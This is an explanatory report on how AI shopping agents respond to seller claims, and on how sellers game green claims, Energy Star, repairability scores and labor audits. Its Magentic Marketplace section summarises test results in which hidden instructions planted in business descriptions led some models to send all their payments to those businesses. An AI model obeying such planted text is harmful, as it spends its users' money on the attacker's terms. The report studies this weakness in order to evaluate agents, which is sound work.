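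The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Across the six pairs of headphones, the value of the best-seller claim to GPT-4o ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and rephrasing the task changed the values of the strongest claims by up to about 8 percentage points. The trials also left out searching, reading reviews and visiting a brand's website, any of which might expose a false claim or make it more persuasive. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer assistant could value the claims very differently.

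### Badges, paid placement and rewritten descriptions

Experiments in ACES, a mock online store for testing shopping agents, also distinguish claims by who makes them, which matters for seller-reported attributes. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, the ACES researchers tested three families of models on eight categories of US retail goods, first using the leading versions of August 2025 and then their successors of December 2025.

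The researchers attached badges to products at random, so a badge carried no information about quality. The next table shows the estimated effects on a product that the August models would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
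| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose a product when its seller had paid for the placement, and much more likely to choose it when the store appeared to endorse it. A seller with the Overall Pick badge could have raised its price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales. That is several times the price premium measured for any sentence in the headphone trials with GPT-4o, although the two experiments used different products and methods.

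An agent can reasonably trust a store's endorsement more than an advertisement, and the pattern suggests that models take some account of the source. But a labor claim in a product description has no tag marking it as the seller's own statement. Because agents heavily favor products with a badge, sellers also have a strong motive to obtain one or to write something that resembles one.

When the researchers told the models to ignore a product's position and prioritize price, the Overall Pick badge had much less influence on their choices. Telling the models only to ignore position had little effect, and products near the top kept an advantage. The badge effects persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. A cleaner product feed therefore won't necessarily make agents more careful.

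Another ACES experiment had an AI model act for a seller. The researchers first had a buying agent shop 200 times from a page of eight products and recorded each product's share of the purchases. They then gave the seller's model the page, the shares and one product's features, and had it rewrite that product's description to appeal to the buyer, with instructions not to invent features. The buying agent then shopped another 200 times.

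On average, the rewritten product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from a few cases. Three quarters of the combinations of product category and model showed no statistically significant change, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and a phone case 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With the December models included, Agile Brand Guide reports significant gains in about a third of the combinations and an average gain for five of the six models, though some edits backfired. The edits were often small. For example, one moved the word "Office" to the front of a lamp's description for a buyer searching for an office lamp.

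These sellers gained customers without making false statements. A seller willing to lie has more options, such as falsely describing a product as "a jacket from a decent factory" to match a search for those words. The experiment doesn't measure how many more customers such a lie would attract.

Results can go out of date quickly. The Fitbit Inspire, a fitness tracker, won about 45% of choices from Claude Sonnet 4 and about 77% from its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Over the same period, the Fitbit's share fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models had improved at easy choices, almost never failing when one product was plainly cheaper or better rated, but they still disagreed about hard ones. A brand that learned what one version favors could lose its advantage at the next update, and a user who had found that version hard to fool could lose that protection.

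### Fake credentials in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports tests with plainly false claims, whereas the experiments described so far used claims the researchers treated as true or badges they assigned at random. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for imaginary customers, and other AI agents answered for the businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

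The researchers then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. One version contained false credentials, including a Michelin Guide listing, a James Beard award nomination, a top rating from the health department and "USDA Organic Certified ingredients". Other versions used made-up reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hidden instructions to the buying agent.

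Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the fake credentials and reviews, though Gemini was sometimes vulnerable to the more aggressive hidden instructions. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to businesses with fake credentials or fake reviews. When businesses used hidden instructions, those two models and GPT-4o often sent them all of their payments.

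The published accounts differ on some details. The text of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page names Sonnet 4, not Sonnet 4.5, as the model that resisted everything. A caption on the same page describes GPT-4.1 as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper groups the two together. Both accounts show the same contrast between the most resistant model and the small open ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

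An agent could resist the credentials without recognizing them as false, because they had no bearing on its task. The customers had asked for dishes, amenities and low prices, and none had asked for an award-winning or organic restaurant. None of the six tactics involved a false claim about something the customer did want, such as the outdoor seating. A value-driven agent has a harder task, because the seller may be lying about what the user has asked it to care about.

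The organic certificate is the closest thing to an environmental claim in this test. It appeared alongside the Michelin listing and the other credentials, so the results can't show its separate effect.

Magentic Marketplace also casts doubt on the hope, raised in the previous section, that agents would compare everything sellers disclose. In the paper's tests, the first business to make an offer won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the third almost never did. Most models contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned a hundred.

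Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse for customers. The researchers measured customers' benefit as the value of the orders that met their needs minus the prices they paid. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, this benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers caution that their market's design may have contributed to the effect.

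These agents often behaved like Milgrom's buyer with limited attention. A factory would gain little by publishing detailed payroll data if the agent had already accepted another seller's offer.

A simpler claim to test is that a seller exists. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. A company's existence is much easier to check than its factory's wages, yet these models evidently accepted the search results as true.

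### When the user states a preference

In the headphone trials, the model was told only that a customer wanted headphones. A value-driven agent has more information, which may change how it responds to a claim.

MIT Media Lab's ABxLab project ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 AI agents, varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges, and compared the agents with people. The agents relied on simple rules and responded to these changes much more strongly than people did. When the user stated a preference, such as a tight budget, the agents treated it almost as a hard rule.

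An agent can check a listed price against a budget, but it can't check factory labor conditions the same way, so it might apply the user's labor preference to the seller's wording instead. The reward for lying would then be larger than the 12 euros that a false labor claim is worth under the scoring formula. If the agent removes every jacket without a labor claim before it compares prices, a seller who makes no claim cannot win the sale at any price. Only the user's budget and competition from other sellers who make the same claim would limit the premium for a false claim.

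A hard rule could also hurt honest sellers who describe their practices carefully. Suppose one brand writes "independent auditors visited two of our three factories" and another writes "all our workers earn a living wage". An agent matching claims to the user's request may reject the accurate statement and keep the sweeping one. ABxLab's finding makes this plausible, but it concerns a budget, which is too different from a labor preference to confirm it.

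Harvard Business Review (2026) reported a test of eight common promotional methods on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently worked as they do on people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. More advanced agents may penalize obvious marketing, according to the article.

The scarcity result fits what Buecheler and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet chose the product with "Only a few left in stock" in 19% of trials at equal prices, while GPT-4o chose it in 95%. The same sentence can therefore make one model more likely to choose a product and another less likely, and an ethical claim that reads like advertising might have the same effect.

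### Claims about wages, emissions and repair

The main results of these experiments concern popularity, expert approval, ratings, scarcity and awards. They don't estimate the effect of a claim about factory wages, a product's emissions or the supply of spare parts. Research on green claims in AI recommendations has tended to study human readers. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) notes earlier findings that sustainability explanations can raise shoppers' awareness and their stated willingness to choose greener products, but says the evidence that these explanations work is thin. It also warns that a language model can write plausible explanations that the product's verified information doesn't support.

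Some of the general results probably also apply to ethical claims. A model that pays more for headphones because of one unsupported sentence has no obvious way to reject an equally plausible sentence about the factory that made them.

The size of the premium for a labor claim is much less certain, and the 12.9% premium for a best-seller claim can't be used to estimate it. Popularity and expert approval suggest how well a product works, which nearly every buyer cares about. Decent wages don't affect how well a jacket works, so a model might ignore them unless the user asks about them, or it might favor ethical products because of its training.

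Price-equivalent auditing could supply that estimate with few changes. Researchers could add "Sewn by fairly paid workers" to one of two identical jackets and raise that jacket's price until the model chose it half the time. They could then repeat the trials with an instruction saying that the user cares about labor. The difference between the two price premiums would show how much more a seller could charge for making the claim when the user gives that instruction.

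The researchers would also have to give the agent something to check, such as a public factory list or an audit summary, to find out whether it can tell a true claim from a false one. This record would support the seller's claim in some trials and contradict it in others. If the agent paid the same premium in both cases, it would be paying for the wording. If the premium disappeared when the record contradicted the claim, lying would earn the seller no premium from that agent, at least where such a record exists and the agent reads it.

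## How environmental labels and repair scores are gamed

Sellers supply much of the information behind official labels and published scores, so an agent that uses them is still relying partly on what sellers report. A better label or score can let a seller charge more even if the product hasn't improved. Some sellers lie, and others exploit the rules to raise a score without improving what it should measure.

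### Vague and unsupported claims

The easiest method is to use words with no fixed meaning. In its listing, a British shop called its wooden puzzles "much more kind to the environment", without saying how or compared with what. Such a claim is hard to prove false. Greenwashing, the usual name for misleading claims of environmental benefit, often takes this form.

*How green are green claims?*, from the British consumer organization Which?, measured how common the problem is in the UK. In June 2024, researchers collected listings for 20,000 products from 32 retail and brand websites, mostly by searching for everyday products and keeping the first few pages of results. After they removed duplicates and poor matches, 8,800 products remained, and about 22% of those had at least one green claim. The researchers then selected 1,000 products with green claims, in proportion to consumer spending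 on each kind of product.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess the listings against the Green Claims Code, the UK competition authority's guidance for businesses. They turned five of the code's six principles into 24 checks, such as whether a listing explains its vague terms. They left out the sixth, that claims must not hide important information, because GPT-4o couldn't reliably identify missing information.

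Of the 1,000 products, 84% failed at least one check, and 62% failed checks under two or more principles.

| Principle | Products checked | Share that failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims must be truthful and accurate | 1,000 | 21% |
| Claims must be clear and unambiguous | 1,000 | 65% |
| Comparisons must be fair and meaningful | 85 | 86% |
| Claims must be substantiated | 1,000 | 62% |
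| Claims must consider the full life cycle | 998 | 12% |

Vague wording and missing evidence caused most of the failures. Of 556 products with a vague or general term, 487 had no justification or explanation for it. In another count, 569 products had no evidence for their claims, and 549 of those had no link or reference to any.

GPT-4o could spot a contradiction within a listing but couldn't determine whether a claim was true, so these figures don't mean that 84% of the products made false claims. A company with excellent evidence would fail a check if it left the evidence out of the listing. GPT-4o also made mistakes when extracting the green claims. People reviewed 5% of the final sample and found its extractions correct 82% of the time. The researchers then searched for the most common error and corrected it.

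A shopping agent could easily run the same kind of check on every listing and ignore empty phrases. Sellers would then have a reason to replace "sustainable" with a claim like "70% recycled polyester", which is clearer and easier to investigate but no harder to make up.

Organic claims are easier to check when a defined standard applies. UK law requires producers of organic food to register with an approved body, and 71% of the organic products in the fresh-food categories displayed a recognized certification. Across all categories, 33 of the 115 products with an organic claim displayed no certification and gave no percentage of organic material. Most of those weren't food, and many were textiles, for which the UK has no similar rule. So an agent can look up the certificate for an organic tomato but may have no standard to check an "organic" cotton blazer against.

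Sellers can also imply that a real certificate covers more of a product than it does. Which?'s *Green claims*, an article about individual products from the study, describes a sofa bed that Argos listed as FSC-certified, "meaning the materials used for this product are responsibly sourced". FSC certification covers wood and other forest materials, not the sofa bed's polyester and foam. An agent that confirmed the certificate was valid could still credit the whole product with a benefit that applies only to its frame.

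Some bad listings are just old. Smirnoff told Which? that the wording about its vodka was out of date, and the toothpaste brand Waken gave a similar answer. An agent that reads a retailer's copy may therefore favor a brand for a claim the brand no longer makes.

In the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), national authorities examined 344 online claims in detail. Traders had provided no easily accessible evidence for 59% of them, and 37% used vague terms such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly". The authorities had reason to believe that 42% might be false or deceptive. They had picked claims that already looked dubious, so the share among all green claims is probably lower.

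CosmeticOBS's *Combating greenwashing* (2025) reports more recent figures from France, where the consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, investigated more than 3,000 establishments in 2023 and 2024 and found serious violations at more than 15% of the businesses it inspected. The 84% from Which? is far higher, but an unexplained "eco-friendly" is enough to fail a Which? check, while the French figure counts only serious violations.

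Vague environmental wording may also increase sales. *Unverifiable Green Signals and Consumer Response in E-Commerce* (2025) examined Chinese listings for electricity-saving devices and so-called battery rejuvenators, which often come with unproven promises. On Taobao and Pinduoduo, listings with vague environmental language had higher sales after the researchers controlled for price and platform. The wording may not have caused the difference, since sellers who write that way may also advertise more. Expert endorsements and lifetime warranties were also associated with higher sales on Taobao, but not on Pinduoduo, where shoppers care more about price.

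### Certification without inspection

A label with an exact standard can still fail if nobody checks the numbers. Energy Star, a US government label, marks products that use less energy than the law allows. The margin was typically 10% to 25% when investigators tested the program in 2009 and 2010. Buyers of labeled products could often claim tax credits or rebates, and federal agencies generally had to choose efficient models.

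*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The companies then applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

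Energy Star approved an alarm clock powered by gasoline. The application form listed the dimensions of a small generator and the model name "Black Gold". An automated system had accepted the energy figures as plausible, and officials said that probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star also approved an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. It approved a computer monitor in less than 30 minutes.

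The investigators also got the label for a dehumidifier that they implausibly described as 20% more efficient than the best comparable product on Energy Star's list. Energy Star emailed to ask whether the number was right and granted the label after the fake company said yes.

Energy Star approved 15 of the 17 products it decided on, though none deserved approval. That is a false-pass rate, the probability that a check approves something that doesn't meet the standard, of 88%. The sample is small, and the investigators designed it to test particular controls. Still, real companies trusted the result enough to ask two of the fake manufacturers about buying their products, as an agent that treated the label as proof would have done.

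Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification, and both rejections came from that group. Officials rejected the ventilating fan after checking with the industry laboratory that the investigators falsely claimed had tested it. They rejected a light bulb because it had no results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner also needed an outside safety test, but the investigators left the file number blank and confirmed by email that the product met the standard. Officials accepted this without contacting the laboratory.

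Energy Star ended self-certification soon afterward, on January 1, 2011, according to Electronic Design's *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* (2011). Its *Third-Party Certification* rules now require a recognized laboratory to test a product and a recognized certification body to review it before it can carry the label. The program has also planned retests of at least 10% of certified models. Manufacturers can dispute a failed retest before they lose the label, and the program publishes a list of disqualified products.

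Energy Star reports that certification bodies retested more than 1,200 products in 2023 and that 74 of them, about 6%, lost the label. This rate isn't directly comparable to the GAO's 88%, which is the share of bad applications that got through. The 6% is the share of retested products that turned out to be bad, so it also depends on how many bad products manufacturers submitted. Light bulbs failed so much more often than other products that the program now watches some of their manufacturers more closely.

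These controls cost money, and Energy Star's management may soon change. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run most of the program. In September, Freedman (2026) reported in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* that the EPA and the Department of Energy were completing a transition plan for the program.

### Crowding at the cutoff

Even when the reported figures are correct, a label with a single cutoff gives manufacturers a reason to aim exactly at it. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) compared the reported electricity use of refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010 with the legal maximum for each type. Most models fell into two clusters, one just meeting that limit and one just meeting the Energy Star requirement.

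The second cluster moved whenever the requirement changed. Before 2004 a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum to earn the label. The requirement rose to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008. Manufacturers usually had a year's notice, and they introduced models that met the new requirement and dropped those that no longer qualified. Few models exceeded the current requirement by much, except when a stricter one was coming.

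Suppose the legal maximum for a refrigerator is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the 20% requirement sets the label's cutoff at 400. A model that uses 405 doesn't get the label, though one that uses 400 would save its owner only about a dollar a year more. Houde found that the label raised a refrigerator's price by 1% to 6%, or $10 to $60 on a $1,000 model. Some buyers in his data were willing to pay far more for the label than they could expect to save on electricity.

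Whether a model at the cutoff reflects gaming depends on how it got there:

- If the manufacturer redesigned a refrigerator that used 450 kilowatt-hours so that it uses 400, the improvement is real and the label caused it. Houde found that the share of models at the Energy Star requirement grew over time, which suggests that this happened often.
- If the manufacturer could have sold a 370 model at a small extra cost but stopped at 400 because the label pays nothing more, the label is accurate but has discouraged a better product. Houde also raises the possibility that manufacturers hold back efficient designs so that regulators won't tighten the requirement.
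- If the manufacturer changed a feature only to get a higher allowance, the model gained a label without using less electricity. That is gaming.

Manufacturers can also qualify a refrigerator for the label by enlarging it, because the legal maximum for electricity use depends on the refrigerator's volume, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker. For example, a larger model with a maximum of 600 kilowatt-hours could earn the label while using 480, even if a smaller one using 405 did not. Houde showed that the combinations of volume and electricity use on the market closely followed these formulas. But buyers who wanted efficient refrigerators may also have wanted large ones, so the pattern doesn't prove that manufacturers enlarged their products to qualify.

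An agent can avoid part of this problem by using the energy figure behind the label. The mandatory US EnergyGuide label estimates each appliance's running costs, though Houde found that many shoppers ignored it. If an agent values each kilowatt-hour saved, it will only slightly prefer a refrigerator that uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year to one that uses 405, and it will give a model that uses 370 credit for saving another 30. Manufacturers would then gain little by just meeting the efficiency cutoff. They would still gain by reporting 390 for a model that uses 400, and Houde's data can't show whether they do, because manufacturers reported the figures themselves.

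### Products built to pass the test

Volkswagen designed diesel cars that met emissions limits only during the official test. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at 11 million.

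The test was official and its limits were exact, but the cars would have passed it again in another laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A retest can catch this kind of cheating only if it differs from the original in ways the manufacturer can't predict.

Energy tests for household appliances have similar weaknesses. According to GAO, Consumer Reports and the Energy Department's inspector general found that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate test results. GAO also describes a long dispute over how to test certain LG refrigerators, which began with complaints from competitors. The department ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some models, and the two sides went to court over the test methods.

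A product can fail a retest without anyone having cheated. Four Haier freezer models may have used more electricity than the company had reported because of a defective part, and Haier agreed to repair them for free. The owner's electricity bill is higher either way, but an agent judging the seller's honesty on other claims should treat a faulty part differently from software that recognizes a test.

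### The French repairability index

Repairability is harder to reduce to one number than electricity use. A repair depends on whether a technician can reach the broken part, whether anyone sells a replacement and how much it costs. In January 2021, France began requiring a repairability score out of 10 on several kinds of products, including smartphones, laptops and washing machines.

The repair score combines several criteria, such as the availability of spare parts and their price relative to the product's, according to a guide for public buyers (e-santé Occitanie, 2026). The official rules, published by Ineris, a French public institute for environmental risks, make each of the five criteria worth 20 points. The total out of 100 is then converted to a mark out of 10.

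Most criteria have sub-criteria. The manufacturer marks each one from 0 to 10 and multiplies the mark by a coefficient. The coefficients below come from TCL's blank score sheet for washing machines, *Fiche d'information à transmettre aux demandeurs*. Samsung's sheet of the same name has the same structure.

| Criterion, worth 20 points | What counts, with coefficients |
|---|---|
| Documents | How long repair and maintenance information stays available (2) |
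| Disassembly | Ease of removing the parts that fail most often (1), tools needed (0.5), type of fasteners (0.5) |
| Availability of spare parts | Years of availability for the parts that fail most often (1) and for other parts (0.5), delivery times for each group (0.3 and 0.2) |
| Price of spare parts | Price of parts compared with the price of the machine (2) |
| Features specific to the product | A usage counter (1), free remote assistance (0.5), a way to reset the software (0.5) |

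The manufacturer or importer calculates the repair score, and shops display it. The French government's *Arrêté du 29 décembre 2020*, which set the rules for smartphones, also applies to sellers on websites and online platforms. No independent laboratory has to confirm a score before it appears on a product.

The score's marks for documents and spare parts depend on what the manufacturer commits to provide and for how many years, according to *Indices de durabilité et de réparabilité*, a guide from the electronics retailer Materiel.net. The manufacturer gets these points years before anyone can tell whether it kept its promises.

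The weights let easy points make up for a bad design. For example, two washing machines might differ only in where the drain pump sits and how long the manufacturer promises to keep documents available. In machine A, a technician can easily reach all five of the parts that fail most often, including the pump. In machine B, the pump is so deep inside that it earns no points for ease of removal, while the other four parts earn full marks. If the five parts count equally, A gets 10 out of 10 for ease of removal and B gets 8. But B gets 9 out of 10 for its manufacturer's longer promise on documents, while A gets 6.

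| Criterion | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6 × 2 = 12 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Disassembly, with 8 out of 10 for both tools and fasteners | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| Availability of spare parts | 16 | 16 |
| Price of spare parts | 12 | 12 |
| Specific features | 14 | 14 |
| Total out of 100 | 72 | 76 |
| Repairability index | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Machine B gets the better score even though its pump is much harder to replace. It loses 2 points for the buried pump and gains 6 for promising longer access to documents. Keeping manuals online for a few more years costs very little compared with redesigning the machine. Longer access has some value, but it won't help an owner whose technician charges three hours of labor to reach the pump.

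An agent that receives only the final mark would choose machine B. One that receives the whole sheet could give more weight to disassembly, or refuse any machine with a very low mark for a part that often fails. In this example it could still miss the problem, because an 8 for ease of removal doesn't show that one part scored zero.

UFC-Que Choisir (2021), a French consumer association, made similar criticisms of the index in its first year. It argued that the weights imperfectly reflect how repairable a product is, since an appliance that is easy to take apart is still hard to repair if parts are missing or too expensive. It also identified points that most products in a category already earned. For example, smartphones and laptops always satisfied one of their category-specific criteria. If every phone earned all 20 points for a criterion, the lowest possible score would be 2 out of 10,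 and phones could differ only on the other 80 points.

The DGCCRF checks the scores after products go on sale. People can use its official form to report a score that looks wrong, giving reasons such as missing documents, parts that can't be removed or excessive prices. The agency uses detailed reports to decide where to inspect. Missing labels are easier to find than wrong calculations. In one round of energy-label inspections, it issued about 135 warnings, 50 injunctions and 12 criminal reports. The most common faults were missing or incorrect labels and missing information sheets.

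*Lettre de la Consommation* (2026), the newsletter of the French law firm Simon Associés, reported in April that the DGCCRF, France's consumer protection authority, had started a large enforcement campaign on repairability and durability scores. The campaign concentrates on online shops, where information about spare parts is often incomplete. A score that doesn't follow the official calculation can lead to a fine, but the authority has invited businesses to report and correct their own mistakes first.

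France has replaced the repairability index with a durability index for some products, starting with televisions and washing machines in 2025. The new index adds reliability, including resistance to wear and ease of maintenance. Its repairability component still gives equal weight to documentation, disassembly, availability of parts and price of parts, so a manufacturer can still offset a poor disassembly score with a good documentation score. The index now matters more to sellers because, according to e-santé Occitanie, French public bodies have had to consider it since January 1, 2026 when buying digital products that have a durability score.

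### Repair classes on phones and tablets

Since June 20, 2025, new phone and tablet models on the EU market have had to carry an EU label showing an energy class from A to G, battery endurance, drop resistance and a repairability class from A to E. Manufacturers determine these ratings and enter them in EPREL, the EU product database. National authorities can test products afterward.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/1669 gives the formula for the repairability class:

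R = 0.25D + 0.15(F + T + P + U + I)

D is the score for disassembly, based on the number of steps it takes to remove important parts. F is for fasteners, T for tools, P for spare parts, U for how long the manufacturer provides software updates, and I for repair information. Each score runs from 1 to 5. A phone needs an R of at least 4.00 for class A and at least 3.35 for class B.

The European repair score puts more weight on the physical work of a repair than the French index does. Disassembly, fasteners and tools account for 55% of the European score and 20% of the French one. Repair information accounts for 15% of the European score.

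High scores on easy criteria can still make up for low scores on hard ones. A phone with the lowest score for disassembly and the highest for the other five criteria would get 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 25 = 4.00, exactly enough for class A. Few real phones would score this way, because a phone that takes many steps to open is unlikely to have ideal fasteners and need no special tools. But a manufacturer just below a class boundary can raise whichever score is cheapest to improve. One more point for software updates, spare parts or repair information adds 0.15 to the total, and promising longer software updates may cost less than redesigning the case.

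When the label took effect, Apple published an account of its methods, arguing that some of the required tests were ambiguous. It wrote that its iPhones had qualified for energy class A but that it had listed them as B in case an outside laboratory interpreted the rules differently and got a worse result. Apple also lowered its ratings for drop resistance.

Apple has an interest in this account, since it suggests that iPhones are better than their labels. But Apple's reasoning shows how a possible retest can affect what a company reports. If Apple had expected nobody to check, it could have claimed the A at no risk. A less cautious manufacturer could read the same ambiguous rule in its own favor and claim an A for a phone no more efficient than an iPhone. The labels would then reflect the companies' attitudes to risk more than their phones' efficiency, and an agent comparing them would prefer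 the less cautious company's phone.

A score can also be wrong because it leaves something out. iFixit, a US company that sells repair parts and tools, takes new devices apart and grades them out of 10. It gave the iPhone 14 a 7 in 2022, largely because Apple had redesigned the phone to open from the back as well as the front. In September 2023 iFixit lowered the grade to 4.

Although the phone's hardware hadn't changed in that year, iFixit changed its grade because of parts pairing, in which software links a component to a particular phone. A repairer could install a genuine Apple screen or battery and still get warnings or lose some functions until Apple's system approved the part. Independent repairers who relied on parts from old phones had the most trouble. The original grade had measured how easily the phone came apart, but not how well it worked after reassembly. Apple has since made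 it easier to use genuine secondhand parts in some newer models.

The redesign was a real improvement, so the first grade wasn't simply a result of gaming. But a manufacturer that knows a score covers only screws and glue could improve those and still control repairs through software. iFixit earns money when people repair their own devices, which gives it a reason to be strict about restrictions on parts. That interest conflicts with the manufacturer's, so an agent could learn something by comparing their claims about a product.

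### Who measures, how exact the rule is and who retests

The cases differ in who produced the result, how much room the rule left and what finally exposed the problem.

| Case | Who produced the result | How exact the rule was | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eco-friendly" listings | Seller | No fixed meaning | A review of the wording |
| Energy Star before 2011 | Manufacturer | An exact limit on energy use | Applications for invented products |
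| Volkswagen diesels | Official test of a rigged car | An exact limit and a known routine | Measurements on the road |
| French repairability index | Manufacturer | Exact weights, some of them applied to promises | Reports from users and later inspections |
| iPhone 14 | iFixit | A grade that left out parts pairing | A year of actual repairs |

Fixing one of these weaknesses can leave the others in place. If a rule is vague, a retest can't clearly disprove a seller's claim, and two honest laboratories may disagree, as Apple feared. If a rule is exact but nobody retests, a dishonest seller knows which number to report. Even a grader with no stake in the sale can measure the wrong thing, as iFixit did at first.

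Retests worked best when the tester didn't need the manufacturer's cooperation. Energy Star can retest models taken off the shelf, and the West Virginia researchers could test a car on the road. A manufacturer can't prepare a refrigerator for inspection if it doesn't know which one the tester will buy. Promises about spare parts are harder to check this way, because the tester would have to come back years later.

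Working conditions are even harder to verify, because a tester who buys a jacket anonymously learns nothing about wages, and factory managers can prepare for an inspector's visit.

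## How factories deceive labor auditors

In a social audit, a private firm inspects a factory and compares the workplace with a code of labor standards. If any outside evidence supports a phrase like "responsibly made" in a jacket's listing, it is usually a social audit.

### What happens during an audit

A brand can inspect a supplier with its own staff, hire an audit firm, or require the factory to earn a certificate and arrange the inspection itself, according to Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021). Transparentem is a US nonprofit that investigates labor abuses in supply chains.

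SA8000 has a reputation as one of the strictest certificates in the clothing industry. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, wrote the standard and licenses inspection companies to award the certificate. A reporter for the newsroom Type Investigations interviewed dozens of auditors, consultants, managers and workers in India about such audits in 2019. SA8000 auditors follow a set routine of touring the factory in the morning, reviewing its books after lunch, and interviewing workers in the afternoon. Factories with more workers require more days of inspection.

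Worker interviews take up little of an audit. *Silenced* (Bryher and Kettell, 2026), a report for the British campaign group Labour Behind the Label, draws on conversations with three audit firms that work in Pakistan. One auditor said that an audit taking two days of an auditor's time leaves two or three hours for talking with workers, typically in the factory during the shift.

Before leaving, the auditors go through their findings with the managers. These closing meetings can last for hours because some managers dispute everything. Managers may send someone to fix a broken exit light and then ask the auditor to look again. If the auditor reports that workers described unpaid overtime, the managers ask for proof. Auditors told Bryher and Kettell that they mostly leave such accounts out unless documents confirm them, partly to protect the workers who talked.

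The firm then sends its report to the brand or decides whether the factory gets a certificate. One auditor explained that certification programs want a yes or no on each point and leave no room for a suspicion, such as that a signature was forged. The certificate gives even less detail, so an agent that reads "made in a certified factory" in a product listing can't tell whether the auditors found everything in order or suspected problems they couldn't prove.

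### Records with hours missing

A factory that underpays for overtime can pass a wage check by deleting hours from its records and leaving the pay alone. Bryher and Kettell describe a clothes presser in Pakistan, whom they call Adnan, who took home 40,000 rupees a month. The legal minimum for his job was 38,348 rupees for a 48-hour week, so his pay looks lawful. But he also worked 18 hours of overtime a week, for which the law requires double pay:

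- regular hours: 48 × 52 ÷ 12 = 208 a month, or about 184 rupees an hour at the minimum wage
- overtime: 18 × 52 ÷ 12 = 78 hours a month at double that rate, or 28,761 rupees
- lawful pay: 38,348 + 28,761 = 67,109 rupees

Adnan was therefore underpaid by 27,109 rupees a month. If a factory left those 78 hours out of its records, an auditor would see a worker earning 1,652 rupees more than the minimum. The pay on the false record would match the bank transfer, so checking the transfer wouldn't expose the deception.

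Other workers told Bryher and Kettell that some of their hours went unrecorded. Some had to clock out at the end of their shift and then return to work without clocking in. One group's payslips listed 12 hours of overtime for months in which they had worked 32 hours of overtime. At another factory, workers refused to sign overtime consent forms, but let their supervisor sign for them after a manager threatened them.

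Kishore Sharfudeen, a former lawyer, audited factories in southern India for the Italian company RINA until 2010. He told Type Investigations that most of the records he saw were false. They showed eight-hour days in factories where he understood 12 hours to be normal. Some fire-training records named workers whom the attendance sheets listed as absent. He eventually accepted false records if they looked perfect, because he believed no factory could pass an audit with its real ones.

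Finding contradictions in a factory's records can even help the factory improve its forgeries. Another Indian auditor said that when records didn't match, a manager at the audit firm usually said to have the factory's consultant fix the paperwork.

An investigation by Transparentem led customers of an Indian manufacturer to order an audit, which found that the manufacturer kept two sets of records, which hid working hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said the second set was a backup in case the attendance system failed, but agreed to change its procedure.

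In Malaysia, workers told Transparentem that after a buyer objected to a housing charge on their payslips, the charge was no longer listed but they still had to pay it. One worker said the factory paid for only 25 of every 50 hours of overtime and kept the pay for the rest to cover housing, electricity and water. The factory denied making deductions from wages.

### Hidden and coached workers

Transparentem's investigators interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. Workers at most of the nearly 20 factories and spinning mills described attempts to deceive auditors. The investigators didn't ask everyone the same questions, and many interviews didn't cover audits. The findings show how factories deceive auditors, but not what share of all factories do so.

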